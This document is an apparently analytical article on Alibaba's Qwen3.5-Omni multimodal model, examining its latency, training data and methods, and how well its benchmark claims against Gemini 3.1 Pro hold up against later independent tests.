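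Once speech has started, the Talker generates it faster than it plays. In Plus, it is more than five times as fast with one request and three times as fast with eight, a real-time factor (RTF) of 0.334. Xu and colleagues reported an RTF of 0.47 for Qwen3-Omni, but comparing the two models' figures directly makes the new one look far more efficient than it is. The old formula also counted the time for a Thinker token and for the decoder, while the new one counts only the Talker and its MTP module. By the old formula, Plus would have an RTF of about 0.45 and Flash about 0.30.

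Users wait longer than these figures suggest, because the request also has to cross the internet and the system has to decide that they have finished speaking. *Qwen3.8-Omni* reports that the successor model, measured through Alibaba's real-time API, produced its first sound after 0.98 to 1.03 seconds for audio input and 1.21 to 1.35 seconds for audio with video. The testers had switched off pause detection, which can take longer than everything else. *VISAGENT* (2026), a paper on another voice system, reports a theoretical delay of 300 milliseconds and a practical one of 1.05 seconds, including 800 milliseconds of waiting to make sure the user had stopped.

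Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* (2026) reports figures for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus from the testing company Artificial Analysis, dated 3 April. Through Alibaba's API, the first text token took 2.44 seconds to arrive, about 15 times the Thinker's theoretical 162 milliseconds. The requests may have been longer than those in the Qwen team's test, and the measurement covers text rather than speech. After that first token, the model wrote 50 tokens a second, close to the theoretical 57.

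## How the model was trained, and what joint training cost

The Qwen team started the Thinker from Qwen3.5, which already handled language and images, and continued training it on text, images, sound and video together. This can damage what a model already knows, because learning to handle sound changes the same parameters that hold its knowledge of, say, chemistry. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* claims that the model performs no worse on text or vision than Qwen models of the same size.

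### An audio encoder that learned from another model's transcripts

The team trained the audio encoder before connecting it to the Thinker. A second network, the decoder, predicted the words in each recording from the encoder's output, and training adjusted both networks to reduce the errors. This requires a transcript for every recording. The training set contained 40 million hours of audio, so the team used transcripts generated by Qwen3-ASR, an Alibaba speech recognition model. The audio was 35% Chinese, 35% English and 30% other languages. If these are shares of the hours, the other languages had about 12 million hours, compared with roughly 2 million in the training of Qwen3-Omni's encoder.

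Consistent errors in the transcripts do more harm than random ones, which tend to cancel out over millions of hours of audio. If Qwen3-ASR always replaces a dialect word with the standard one, for example, the encoder learns that the two are the same.

The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) shows where such errors are most likely. The larger public version has a word error rate of 1.6% on clearly read English, but about 16% on conversations in 16 English accents. Its error rates are also about 16% for 22 Chinese dialects and for Mandarin in extreme noise. Its average error rate is 4.9% across 12 widely spoken languages, 6.6% across 20, and 12.6% across all 30 that it supports. The remaining ten, which include Czech, Greek and Swedish, must therefore average about 25%, compared with about 11% for the older model Whisper-large-v3 by the same calculation.

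Transcripts also leave out most of what isn't speech. Qwen3-ASR returns an empty transcript when it detects no words, so a recording of the knocking boiler alone would have a blank label. If the recording included the tenant's question, the label would contain its six words but omit the knocking and the tenant's fear. A tenth of the training data for Qwen3-Omni's encoder came from audio understanding tasks, but the team mentions no such share for the new encoder. It may have learned about non-speech sounds mainly in the later stages.

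The finished model can be more accurate than the transcripts. On KeSpeech, a test of Chinese dialects, Plus has an error rate of 3.5%, compared with 5.1% for the larger public Qwen3-ASR model.

### Pretraining

The team first froze the language model's parameters and trained the audio and image encoders separately to work with it. It trained each encoder's adapter first, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use, and then trained the encoder itself. In earlier models, the team had trained the encoder and adapter together at this stage. Xu and colleagues say the team stopped doing this because the encoder may learn to compensate for the frozen model's limitations, which can make the encoder's perception worse.

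The team then unfroze all parameters for the general stage, the largest whose size it has published. It gives the total as about 4 trillion tokens, although its figures for the separate kinds of data add up to 4.29 trillion:

| Data in the general stage (trillions of tokens) | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Audio | 0.77 | 1.99 |
| Images | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Video without sound | 0.05 | 0.14 |
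| Video with sound | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Sum | 2.26 | 4.29 |

The text presumably helps keep the model from forgetting what it learned as Qwen3.5. The amount of audio grew more than the table shows, because each token now covers twice as much time. If all the audio tokens represent sound, the total rose from about 17 million hours to 88 million.

Training examples in this stage had at most 32,768 tokens, enough for about 87 minutes of sound. In the last stage, the team raised the limit to 262,144 tokens and used a larger share of long recordings and videos. The team reports significant improvements on long inputs but gives no before-and-after scores, and it doesn't say how many tokens the last stage used.

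The team also claims that it trained the model on more than 100 million hours of "audio-visual" data. The audio in the general stage accounts for most of that:

1.99 trillion tokens / 6.25 tokens per second / 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 88 million hours

The true figure is lower if the 1.99 trillion tokens include text, such as transcripts. Video with sound adds only about 1.4 million hours, if its 0.29 trillion tokens are counted at about 58 a second, the rate for a 50-minute episode on Alibaba Cloud's service. The remaining hours could come from the long-context stage, the encoder's own training data or the recordings for the Talker. The claim is therefore plausible as a total for the whole project, but nearly all of those hours must be audio without video.

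The team doesn't say where the recordings, images and videos came from, or how much computing power it used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Plus's exact size is unpublished, but if it has 17 billion active parameters like the open Qwen3.5 model, the general stage took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations.

### Answering spoken questions as well as written ones

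After pretraining, the team trained specialist models for areas such as reasoning, coding, vision and audio. Each specialist generated training examples in its area, and the Thinker learned from all of these examples. All of the specialists started from Qwen3.5, which can't take in sound, so the team must have added an audio encoder to the audio specialist. The coding specialists are relevant to whether the model's ability to write code from video was emergent, which is discussed later.

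The Thinker still answered spoken questions worse than written ones, a common problem. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) traces it to forgetting, in which a model loses some of its language ability while learning to handle speech, and misalignment, in which it treats the same content differently when it is spoken than when it is written.

To narrow the gap, the team collected questions in both spoken and written form. The model answered the written version, and the team then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken version. If W is the written question, A is the audio, and π is the probability that the model assigns to a token, training minimises:

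−Σ log π(yₜ | A, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where the answer y comes from π(· | W)

The team calls this "on-policy distillation", but the term usually means something else. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define it, the student model writes its own answer and a teacher guides it along the way. For a spoken question, the student would have to answer from the audio. A teacher that has the written question could then score each token:

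log q(yₜ | W, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | A, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where y comes from π(· | A)

Here q is the probability the teacher assigns. Suppose somebody asks aloud how many minutes are in a week, and the student begins, "A week has five days". The teacher gives "five" a very low probability, so the score is negative and training discourages that token. Under the Qwen team's method, the student sees only the correct answer, so it gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Song and Zheng note that in the worst case, an error rate of ε per step can lead to a total error that grows with ε times the square of the answer's length.

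The Qwen team may have chosen the name because the model's own answers to written questions serve as the targets. But Xu and colleagues used the term in its usual sense for Qwen3-Omni, where the student wrote the answers and training brought its token probabilities closer to those of a larger Qwen3 model.

Whether a model trains on a teacher's fixed answers or on the teacher's scores of its own answers can affect the results. *X-OPD* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on Qwen3-Omni. Before any extra training, the model scored on average 11.3% below its text-only counterpart on spoken questions and 5.5% below it on written ones. Training on fixed answers from that counterpart widened the gap on speech to 19.6%, while having the counterpart score the model's own answers narrowed it to 3.4%. Training on fixed answers also did more damage to other abilities. On MMAR,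 a test of reasoning about sound, speech and music, it reduced accuracy from 71.3% to 59.9%, while training on the model's own answers reduced it to 69.3%.

Cao and colleagues took their fixed answers from a separate model and used only about 28,000 pairs of questions, so their results don't show that the Qwen team's method failed. Another method they tested, GKD, widened the gap to 20.2%, though it normally also trains on a student model's own answers. The Qwen team hasn't published scores for the same questions in spoken and written form, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

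The method also depends on choosing questions whose written and recorded versions mean the same thing, as Cao and colleagues require. Given the written words "Is it supposed to do that?", the model can only ask what "it" is. Training it to give the same answer to the tenant's recording would teach it to ignore the knocking. The Qwen team doesn't describe how it chose its pairs.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The team used it to address problems they had noticed in long conversations, where the model switched languages without being asked, drifted out of its assigned persona or stopped following earlier instructions. The team hasn't published the rating rules or measured how much this stage helped.

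### Training the Talker

The Talker had its own four training stages. It first learned from more than 20 million hours of multilingual speech, together with its context. The team then continued training on the best of this data, because noise in the full set had caused the Talker to produce speech that didn't match the text. In the same stage, they extended its context window to 64,000 tokens, a quarter of the Thinker's. In the third stage, the Talker learned from human annotators' preferences between pairs of recordings and from rewards based on fixed rules. Finally, the team fine-tuned it on particular speakers' voices.

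Models that generate text and speech together can produce less accurate text than when they generate text alone. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to correct this problem. Qwen3.5-Omni should also avoid most of it because it has a separate Talker.

### Did adding sound make the model worse at text and vision?

The team compared Plus with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on 44 tests:

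| Tests | Plus ahead | Tied | Plus behind | Average difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text (14) | 1 | 1 | 12 | −1.4 |
| Still images and documents (24) | 8 | 1 | 15 | 0.0 |
| Video (6) | 6 | 0 | 0 | +1.8 |

Most of the deficits on text are under 3 points. Plus scores 85.9 against 86.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 83.9 against 85.9 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The exception is AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, where Plus scores 57.0 against 62.0. On LongBench v2, another test with long texts, the deficit is only 0.6 points. Plus leads only on IFBench, a test of instruction following, where it scores 1.5 points higher.

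Any one of the smaller differences could be chance, but the pattern across the text tests probably isn't. If each of the 13 untied text tests were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 1 in either direction would happen about once in 300 tries. The text results therefore show a small loss, although the team describes Plus as "on par". The 15 to 8 split on still images could easily be chance. The team credits Plus's lead on video to training on picture and sound together, but Plus also had extra training on video, which could also explain the lead.

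The team wrongly calls the comparison model Plus's "text-only counterpart". According to Qwen, Qwen3.5-Plus is the hosted version of the 397-billion-parameter vision-language model, and Alibaba says it trained that model on trillions of vision-language tokens. The results therefore measure the effect of adding sound to a model already trained on images and text. It is also impossible to check whether the two models are the same size. The team gives no counterpart of similar size for Flash. Flash scores below Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on all 14 text tests, by 11 points on average, but a smaller model would be expected to do worse.

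Xu and colleagues ran a better experiment for Qwen3-Omni, pretraining three models of the same size on text alone, on text and vision, and on text, vision and sound. All three used the same text, the two with vision used the same images and video, and the team matched the training schedules. The model with sound beat the text-only model on seven of 13 text tests, tied on one and lost on five. It also beat the model with text and vision on nine of 12 vision tests. Pretraining with sound did no visible harm, at least at that size.

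But those models had not yet gone through post-training. In the team's own results, the finished Qwen3-Omni scored below its text counterpart on 10 of 11 text tests, and the gap on the logic test ZebraLogic was 14 points. So the loss in text ability may occur mostly in post-training. Plus scores much closer to its text counterpart than Qwen3-Omni did, but the team hasn't repeated the controlled experiment for Qwen3.5-Omni.

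Outside tests of Plus roughly agree with the team's scores. Dataconomy reprints Artificial Analysis results of 82.6 on GPQA, 51.2 on IFBench and 52.7 on AA-LCR, which are 1 to 4 points below the team's. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Plus scores 38.6 and the open Qwen3.5 model scores 45 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Part of that gap probably comes from Qwen3.5's thinking mode, which is on by default and which Plus lacks, rather than from the addition of sound.

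The lack of a thinking mode lowers Plus's scores far more than joint training did. The team's comparison used Qwen3.5 with thinking turned off. Qwen reports that Qwen3.5 with thinking on scores 83.6 on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 65.6 for Plus, and 76.5 on IFBench, compared with 52.6 for Plus. Qwen also gives scores with thinking for five of the six video tests, and Plus is behind on three of them.

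## What the 215 best results count, and the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro

At launch, The Decoder broke down the 215 best results that the Qwen team claims for Plus:

| Kind of result | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Audio-visual benchmarks | 3 |
| Audio benchmarks | 5 |
| Speech recognition benchmarks | 8 |
| Translation tasks for single languages | 156 |
| Recognition tasks for single languages | 43 |

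The last two rows, which cover tasks such as transcribing Czech or translating Swahili into English, account for 199 of the 215, or 93%.

In the audio and audio-visual tables of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model from another company, so a "best" result there means only that Plus beat one competitor. The tables include no specialised recognition or translation system.

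The count leaves out the tests that Plus lost. Plus beat Gemini outright on three of eight audio-visual tests and on five of nine tests of audio understanding and dialogue, which matches the first two rows. The team tested speech recognition in 60 languages from Fleurs, a collection of sentences read aloud. If the 43 single-language results come from that set, Plus did not beat Gemini in the other 17 languages. For translation, the team paired 59 of the languages with English and Chinese. Translating only into English and Chinese would give 116 tasks, so the 156 wins must include both directions. Plus would then have won about two thirds of 230 possible tasks.

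Winning in so many languages is evidence of breadth, since a model that was good only at English and Chinese couldn't do it. But the count treats tiny and large wins equally, and Plus's average lead in translation is only 0.7 points. The 199 results also aren't independent, because most or all of them come from the same dataset. A badly worded prompt for Gemini, for example, could make it lose in dozens of languages at once. The total also depends on how finely the team divides its tests. If translation counted as one test and the individual recognition languages counted only towards the Fleurs average, the 215 would shrink to 17.

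### Sound, music and conversation

The comparison on audio understanding and dialogue looks like this, with higher scores better throughout:

| Test | What the model has to do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMAU | Answer questions about speech, music and other sounds | 81.1 | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| MMAR | Answer harder questions that take several steps, often about mixed sounds | 83.7 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
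| MMSU | Understand speech, including how people say things | 81.3 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| RUL-MuchoMusic | Answer questions about music | 59.6 | 72.4 | 60.5 |
| SongFormBench, HarmonixSet | Divide songs into sections such as verse and chorus | 75.6 / 46.8 / 77.9 | 81.1 / 72.9 / 85.3 | 80.6 / 67.8 / 83.4 |
| SongFormBench, Chinese songs | The same | 78.1 / 43.2 / 71.9 | 87.1 / 65.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 66.4 / 84.6 |
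| VoiceBench | Respond to spoken requests as a voice assistant | 88.9 | 93.1 | 87.8 |
| URO-Bench-pro | Understand, reason and converse in spoken dialogue | 69.1 / 84.0 / 99.2 | 66.3 / 86.3 / 99.8 | 64.1 / 83.8 / 98.7 |
| SpeechRole | Play a character in conversation | 124.2 | 123.5 | 119.8 |
| WildSpeech-Bench | Respond to realistic spoken requests | 76.3 | 75.4 | 72.2 |

SongFormBench has three scores, one for labelling a song's sections correctly and two for placing their boundaries, to within half a second and to within three seconds. Plus's lead is largest on the half-second measure, at 26 points for the HarmonixSet songs.

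Plus also leads by 12.8 points on RUL-MuchoMusic, and the test's design makes this result fairly convincing. RUL-MuchoMusic is a corrected version of an earlier test, MuChoMusic. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the original questions to language models that can't process sound. The best model answered 56.4% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. One question was which instrument starts a piece, and the options were a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the tune because it isn't an instrument, and correctly chose the guitar because guitars often open folk and pop songs.

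Zang and colleagues kept the recordings, questions and correct answers but wrote new wrong answers. To choose among them, they measured how strongly a text-only model is drawn to the wrong answers:

PI = P(wrong answers | question) / P(all answers | question)

PI stands for "perceptual index", and P is the probability that the text-only model assigns. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a PI of 0.75. The average PI was 0.427 on the original test and 0.861 on the new one, where text-only models scored close to chance. *PianoBench* (2026), a newer music test, uses this method's approach to wrong answers.

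The text-only model in this procedure was Qwen 2.5 7B, an older Alibaba model, so the new wrong answers are ones that a Qwen model is likely to choose. If this affects the comparison, it should lower Plus's score more than Gemini's. Plus's lead is therefore good evidence that it extracts more information from a music recording than Gemini does.

The general sound tests are much closer. The Qwen team describes Plus's 1.1-point lead on MMAU as "superior performance" and its 3.7-point deficit on MMAR as "comparable results". MMAR has 1,000 questions, according to *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), so Gemini answered 37 more of them correctly. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is roughly:

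√(0.800 × 0.200 / 1,000 + 0.837 × 0.163 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

Two equally good models would differ by 3.7 points or more only about 3% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably even smaller, because both models answered the same questions. On a test of that size, a 1.1-point difference could easily be chance, so the MMAU result is the more reasonable of the two to call comparable.

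This matters for the claim in the report's introduction that Plus surpasses Gemini in audio reasoning, because MMAR requires more reasoning about sound than any other test in the table. Plus does lead by 2.3 points on the reasoning part of URO-Bench-pro.

In the introduction, the team again claims a general lead in dialogue, but only VoiceBench clearly supports it. Gemini is ahead by less than a point on SpeechRole and WildSpeech-Bench, and the URO-Bench-pro results are split. The team is more accurate when discussing the results, where it claims a significant lead on VoiceBench and says that Plus matches Gemini on the rest.

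### Sound and picture together

The eight audio-visual tests gave these results:

| Test | What the model has to do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Flash | In launch chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DailyOmni | Connect sounds and events in short clips of daily life | 82.7 | 84.6 | 81.8 | Yes |
| Qualcomm IVD | Answer spoken questions about what a camera shows | 66.2 | 68.5 | 66.3 | Yes |
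| Omni-Cloze | Describe clips in detail | 57.2 | 64.8 | 63.0 | Yes |
| WorldSense | Answer questions on a wide range of videos | 65.5 | 62.8 | 57.9 | Yes |
| AVUT | Answer questions on videos in which the sound matters | 85.6 | 85.0 | 81.4 | Yes |
| AV-SpeakerBench | Work out who says what, and when | 75.1 | 71.3 | 65.2 | No |
| VideoMME, with sound | Answer questions on videos of up to an hour | 89.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 | No |
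| OmniGAIA | Research answers with web search and other tools | 68.9 | 57.2 | 33.9 | No |

Alibaba's launch chart, as The Decoder reproduced it, had only the first five of the eight tests. Gemini has its largest leads on the three missing ones. Plus is ahead by an average of 1.7 points on the five tests but behind by 1.5 on all eight. The widest gap is on OmniGAIA, in Gemini's favour, but The Decoder's caption put it on Omni-Cloze and said that Plus "leads or matches" Gemini across audio-visual benchmarks.

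Alibaba published some of these results in its launch tables. The day after the release, Dogra (2026) took the VideoMME and OmniGAIA scores from those tables and reported in *Qwen3.5-Omni is here! Scaling up to a Native Omni-modal AGI* that Gemini was ahead on both. The omission therefore mainly misled people who saw only the chart.

Plus has its largest lead on Omni-Cloze, a test that comes partly from Alibaba. *Omni-Captioner* (Ma, Xu et al., 2025) introduced the test, and five of its authors worked on the Qwen team, including Jin Xu, who was lead author on the reports for the two earlier Omni models. The test has 2,320 clips averaging 34 seconds. The model being tested describes a clip, and a separate language model then uses only that description to fill in 30 blanks in a prepared text. For each blank, it chooses one of four answers or "not given".

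A missing detail lowers the score as much as a wrong one, so the test favours long descriptions. When Ma and colleagues tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, it got 43.6% of the blanks right and 5.2% wrong, and its descriptions left out the other 51.1%. A prompt that asked for more detail might have changed that score considerably. The test also can't reliably penalise invented details that match no blank.

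Ma and colleagues asked annotators to compare pairs of descriptions for detail, and the resulting ranking of seven models correlated strongly with the models' Omni-Cloze scores (r = 0.91). This is some evidence that the test measures detail as people judge it, but detailed description is only one part of understanding a video.

VideoMME tests how well a model follows long recordings more than DailyOmni does. Its videos range from under two minutes to an hour, while DailyOmni's last 30 or 60 seconds. Gemini got 11.0% of the questions wrong and Plus 16.3%, so Plus made about 50% more mistakes. Sound seems to have helped Plus only a little. In the team's separate comparison of vision skills, apparently with the sound off, Plus scored 81.9 on VideoMME, 1.8 points lower.

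OmniGAIA is a different sort of test because success depends heavily on using tools well. *OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 tasks in which the model has to pick up clues from a video, or from a picture and a recording, and then search the web or run code to find the answer. In their own tests, Li and colleagues found ineffective tool use in 81% of Qwen3-Omni's attempts and 35% of Gemini 3 Pro's, while errors in hearing were less common, at 34% and 14%.

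Qwen3-Omni scored 13.3 and called a tool once in every five tasks on average. Plus scored 57.2, a big improvement even though the Qwen team used a different prompt. Part of the improvement may come from Plus having learned to call the tools at all.

Gemini may have had an advantage on OmniGAIA. Li and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to extract details from the recordings and Gemini 3 Pro to help screen the finished questions. Questions written this way are more likely to depend on details that Gemini models can detect. Three human reviewers checked every question against the original media, which should have caught wrong answers, but they couldn't add questions about details that Gemini had not extracted.

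### What is known about the test conditions

The Qwen team published these scores itself and gives few details of how it tested Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro normally reasons at some length before it answers, but the team doesn't say how much reasoning it allowed. It also doesn't say how many video frames each model received, which could matter a lot on an hour-long video. For VideoMME, the team notes only that it turned on `use_audio_in_video`, a setting in Qwen's own software, and doesn't explain how Gemini received the sound.

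Such choices can change a score by more than the gaps in the table. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 32.7% on GAIA, a similar test of tool use, when one program connected it to its tools and 19.4% when another did. That 13.3-point difference is larger than Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Plus on OmniGAIA. Settings can also affect simple multiple-choice tests. Zang and colleagues got lower MuChoMusic scores for several audio models than those published, and attributed the difference to the settings for generating text.

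Scores on open-ended questions also depend on the judge. On OmniGAIA, a language model decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, and the Qwen team used the thinking version of the same model for every system it tested. The team also left out the instruction to think and the required answer format. It doesn't name a judge for the dialogue tests, although some of those also need one to grade free-form replies.

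Still, the OmniGAIA score doesn't suggest that the Qwen team handicapped Gemini. Li and colleagues measured 62.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, the version before 3.1, and the Qwen team reported a higher score, 68.9, for 3.1 Pro. Results that favour Gemini generally deserve somewhat more trust than those that favour Plus, because Alibaba had good reason to look for mistakes in tests that its own model lost.

### Does Plus match Gemini on audio-visual understanding?

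The team's conclusion that Plus matches Gemini in "comprehensive audio-visual understanding" holds only if the team tested both models fairly, the tests cover that skill, and the differences are small enough to ignore.

The best case for the conclusion starts by excluding OmniGAIA. It is reasonable to treat tool use as a separate skill, since a model can understand a video well and still be bad at web searches. On the other seven tests, Plus trails Gemini by an average of 0.1 points, with three wins and four losses. If Gemini was allowed to reason at length before answering, which Plus can't do, the two models may be even closer in how well they see and hear than in their scores.

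But if tool use counts as a separate skill, writing exhaustive descriptions should too. The near-tie depends on Plus's 7.6-point lead on Omni-Cloze, which the Qwen team helped design and which is the test most sensitive to how much a model writes. Without it, Gemini leads on four of the six remaining tests, all of them question-answering, and by an average of 1.4 points across all six.

The differences behind that average also vary by task. Plus is slightly ahead on everyday clips and spoken questions about a camera view, nearly level on AVUT, 3.8 points behind at working out who is speaking, and 5.3 points behind on VideoMME. Users would probably notice a difference between the models when asking about an hour-long recording of a meeting, but might not with a short clip.

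Plus may trail because it lacks a thinking mode, but that doesn't justify the claim either, since customers can't turn on a mode the model doesn't have. For audio-visual understanding, the team's own results support the weaker claim that Plus comes close to Gemini 3.1 Pro and beats it on some tests.

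## How the model did in later tests

Four papers published between September and November 2026 report new tests of Qwen3.5-Omni. The Plus version scored 3 to 23 points out of 100 below Gemini 3.1 Pro in three of them, and the Flash version scored 23 points below it in the fourth. Two of the papers have authors from Alibaba, and the other two have authors from Tencent, a competing Chinese AI developer.

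### Questions that need both sound and picture

*EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,027 multiple-choice questions about 392 videos, each one to twelve minutes long. The team, which came from universities and Tencent and included nobody from Alibaba, chose recent videos because they were less likely to be in the models' training data.

Hu and colleagues meant their test's questions to require both sound and picture, which questions in older tests don't always do. In WorldSense, one of the eight audio-visual tests in Alibaba's technical report, they found that models could answer 14.4% of the questions from the wording alone, 14.2% from the sound alone and 15.7% from the picture alone. They tried each of their own questions on models that had only the text, only the sound or only the picture, and rewrote the ones that could be answered this way.

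A model also has to say when in the video the evidence for its answer occurs. Hu and colleagues compare those times with intervals marked by human annotators and compute two scores:

Coverage = s/2 × (audio segments found / all audio segments + visual segments found / all visual segments)

Bottleneck = s × min(IoU for audio, IoU for picture)

Here s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. IoU (intersection over union) is the time that the two sets of intervals share, divided by the time that either covers. Suppose the decisive remark lasts from second 10 to second 20, and the model gives 15 to 25. The two intervals share 5 of the 15 seconds they cover, so the IoU is 0.33. If the model also places the visual evidence perfectly and answers correctly, its coverage is 1 but its bottleneck score is 0.33.

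| Model | Correct answers (%) | Coverage (%) | Bottleneck (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 96.8 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 63.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 58.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 49.0 | 36.0 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 40.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 37.7 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni, no thinking | 25.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

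Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered almost twice as many questions correctly as its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni. But it trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 23.3 points, about eleven times the standard error of the difference. It also trailed MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that anyone can download, by 7.8 points.

In Alibaba's own tests, Gemini's average lead on audio-visual question answering was only 1.4 points, excluding the description and tool-use tests. In EvaOmni, Gemini led by 17 points on questions about matching sounds to events, 26 on basic understanding and 34 on complex reasoning. Part of the difference may come from questions in Alibaba's tests that a model can answer from the wording alone, which don't show how well it understands sound. Harder reasoning in EvaOmni may also contribute, since Gemini's lead was largest on those questions.

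Plus has no thinking mode, which could hurt it on the complex questions. The older Qwen3-Omni provides only weak evidence of this. It scored 24.8% with thinking and 25.2% without, but at that level it may have been guessing on most questions either way. Video settings probably don't explain the result, since Hu and colleagues gave every model the same material, at one frame a second with the longer side of each frame reduced to 480 pixels.

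Plus was also imprecise about when things happened. In about three quarters of its correct answers, the time span it gave for the sound, the picture or both overlapped poorly with the correct one (an intersection over union, or IoU, below 0.5). The share was 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. The moments Plus cites to support its answers are therefore worth checking.

### Conversation over a video call

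*OmniVChat* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models reply when a user talks to them on camera. Half of the 18 authors have ties to Alibaba, including Jin Xu of the Qwen team. The test has 2,800 dialogues with computer-generated video and sound, 1,766 in English and 1,034 in Chinese. A separate set has 360 recorded by people.

An Alibaba language model, Qwen3.7-Max, grades each reply against a checklist divided into tiers. A tier counts only if the reply has met everything in the tiers before it. In one dialogue, a user asks about the pattern on a mug. A reply that isn't in English scores zero. One in English earns a point each for identifying a reindeer, saying it is red, saying it is a silhouette and having a relaxed tone. "It's a red reindeer" gets two points out of four, because a reply that leaves out the silhouette can't earn the point for tone.

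These are the results on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Skill | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Omni after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing absent objects and false claims | 63.7 | 36.1 | 18.6 | 66.7 |
| Responding to emotion | 78.7 | 66.2 | 69.4 | 65.1 |
| Describing its own identity and limits | 34.1 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 73.4 |
| Linking words to objects and speakers | 66.6 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
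| Following the state of the conversation | 62.9 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 57.3 |
| Overall | 60.7 | 53.3 | 46.5 | 65.2 |
| Dialogues recorded by people | 53.7 | 48.2 | 40.2 | 63.2 |

Plus did worst on the first skill, avoiding hallucination, where it scored 27.6 points less than Gemini. In this test, the user asks about an object that isn't there or says something that the picture contradicts, and the model should point this out. The judge was a Qwen model, which might be expected to favour Qwen's style of reply, so Plus's low score is more credible. The gap on the recorded dialogues is smaller and could be due to chance, since there are only 360 of them.

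The last column suggests the weakness is fairly easy to correct. He and colleagues trained the older and smaller Qwen3-Omni on up to 5,600 additional generated dialogues, after which it scored higher than Plus on every skill except responding to emotion. The training based its rewards on the same sort of checklist that the test uses, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. But the model also improved by 23 points on the recorded dialogues, none of which it had trained on.

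### Knowing when to stay silent

An open microphone picks up a lot of speech that isn't meant for the assistant. If a tenant asks "Is it supposed to do that?" while a plumber is working on the boiler, the assistant should probably say nothing.

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni Demand Understanding*, built a test of 2,078 scenes, some with a request to the assistant and some with speech that only resembles one. Actors recorded 277 of the scenes, and AI models generated the rest. The model has to determine whether there is a request, what the user wants, when the request comes, what the words are and who is speaking. This paper also has authors from Alibaba, including Jin Xu.

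On scenes with sound and picture, Plus averaged 69.6, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 72.6. But when nobody in these scenes had made a request, Plus reported one 73.8% of the time and Gemini 40.6%. On scenes with sound alone, the rates were 55.3% and 31.7%. These errors have little effect on the average because detecting a request makes up only 15% of it, while working out what the user wants makes up 60%.

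*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Flash. The researchers, from Renmin University and Tencent, generated 1,000 clips that resemble video calls, in Chinese and English, and asked each model either to reply or to return a marker for silence. Silence was the right response in 11.3% of the clips. Where a reply was needed, the model got half credit for addressing the right request in the user's language, and full credit if the content was also right.

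Flash scored 34.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.9. The older Qwen3-Omni also beat Flash, scoring 35.7 without thinking and 44.8 with it. Among the 16 subcategories, Flash scored 13.5 to Gemini's 58.8 on whom to answer, 17.5 to 81.3 on when to answer, and 37.1 to 54.3 on which background speech matters. Flash beat Gemini by 74.5 to 50.9 in one of the four subcategories on unstated needs and feelings.

Both tests measure the model's judgement about finished clips. A developer could reduce unwanted replies in a live product by requiring a wake word or a button press, but this would make the conversation less natural.

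### What Alibaba's next paper shows about Plus

*Qwen3.8-Omni*, the September 2026 paper on the successor, includes Plus as a comparison model and gives its scores on 13 of the launch tests of audio understanding, dialogue and audio-visual skills. There is little sign that Alibaba made the older model look weak, although it had an interest in doing so. On 11 of the tests, Plus's score is within 1.1 points of its launch result. Its OmniGAIA score is identical, so the team may have reused the old result.

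The exception is Qualcomm IVD, the test with spoken questions about a camera view. In April, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* claimed a lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro "by a substantial margin", with 68.5 against 66.2. In September, Plus scored 65.6, which would put it behind. On AVUT, Plus rose from 85.0 to 85.9, just above Gemini's April score of 85.6. Leads of two or three points in the launch tables can evidently disappear when the same company retests the same model.

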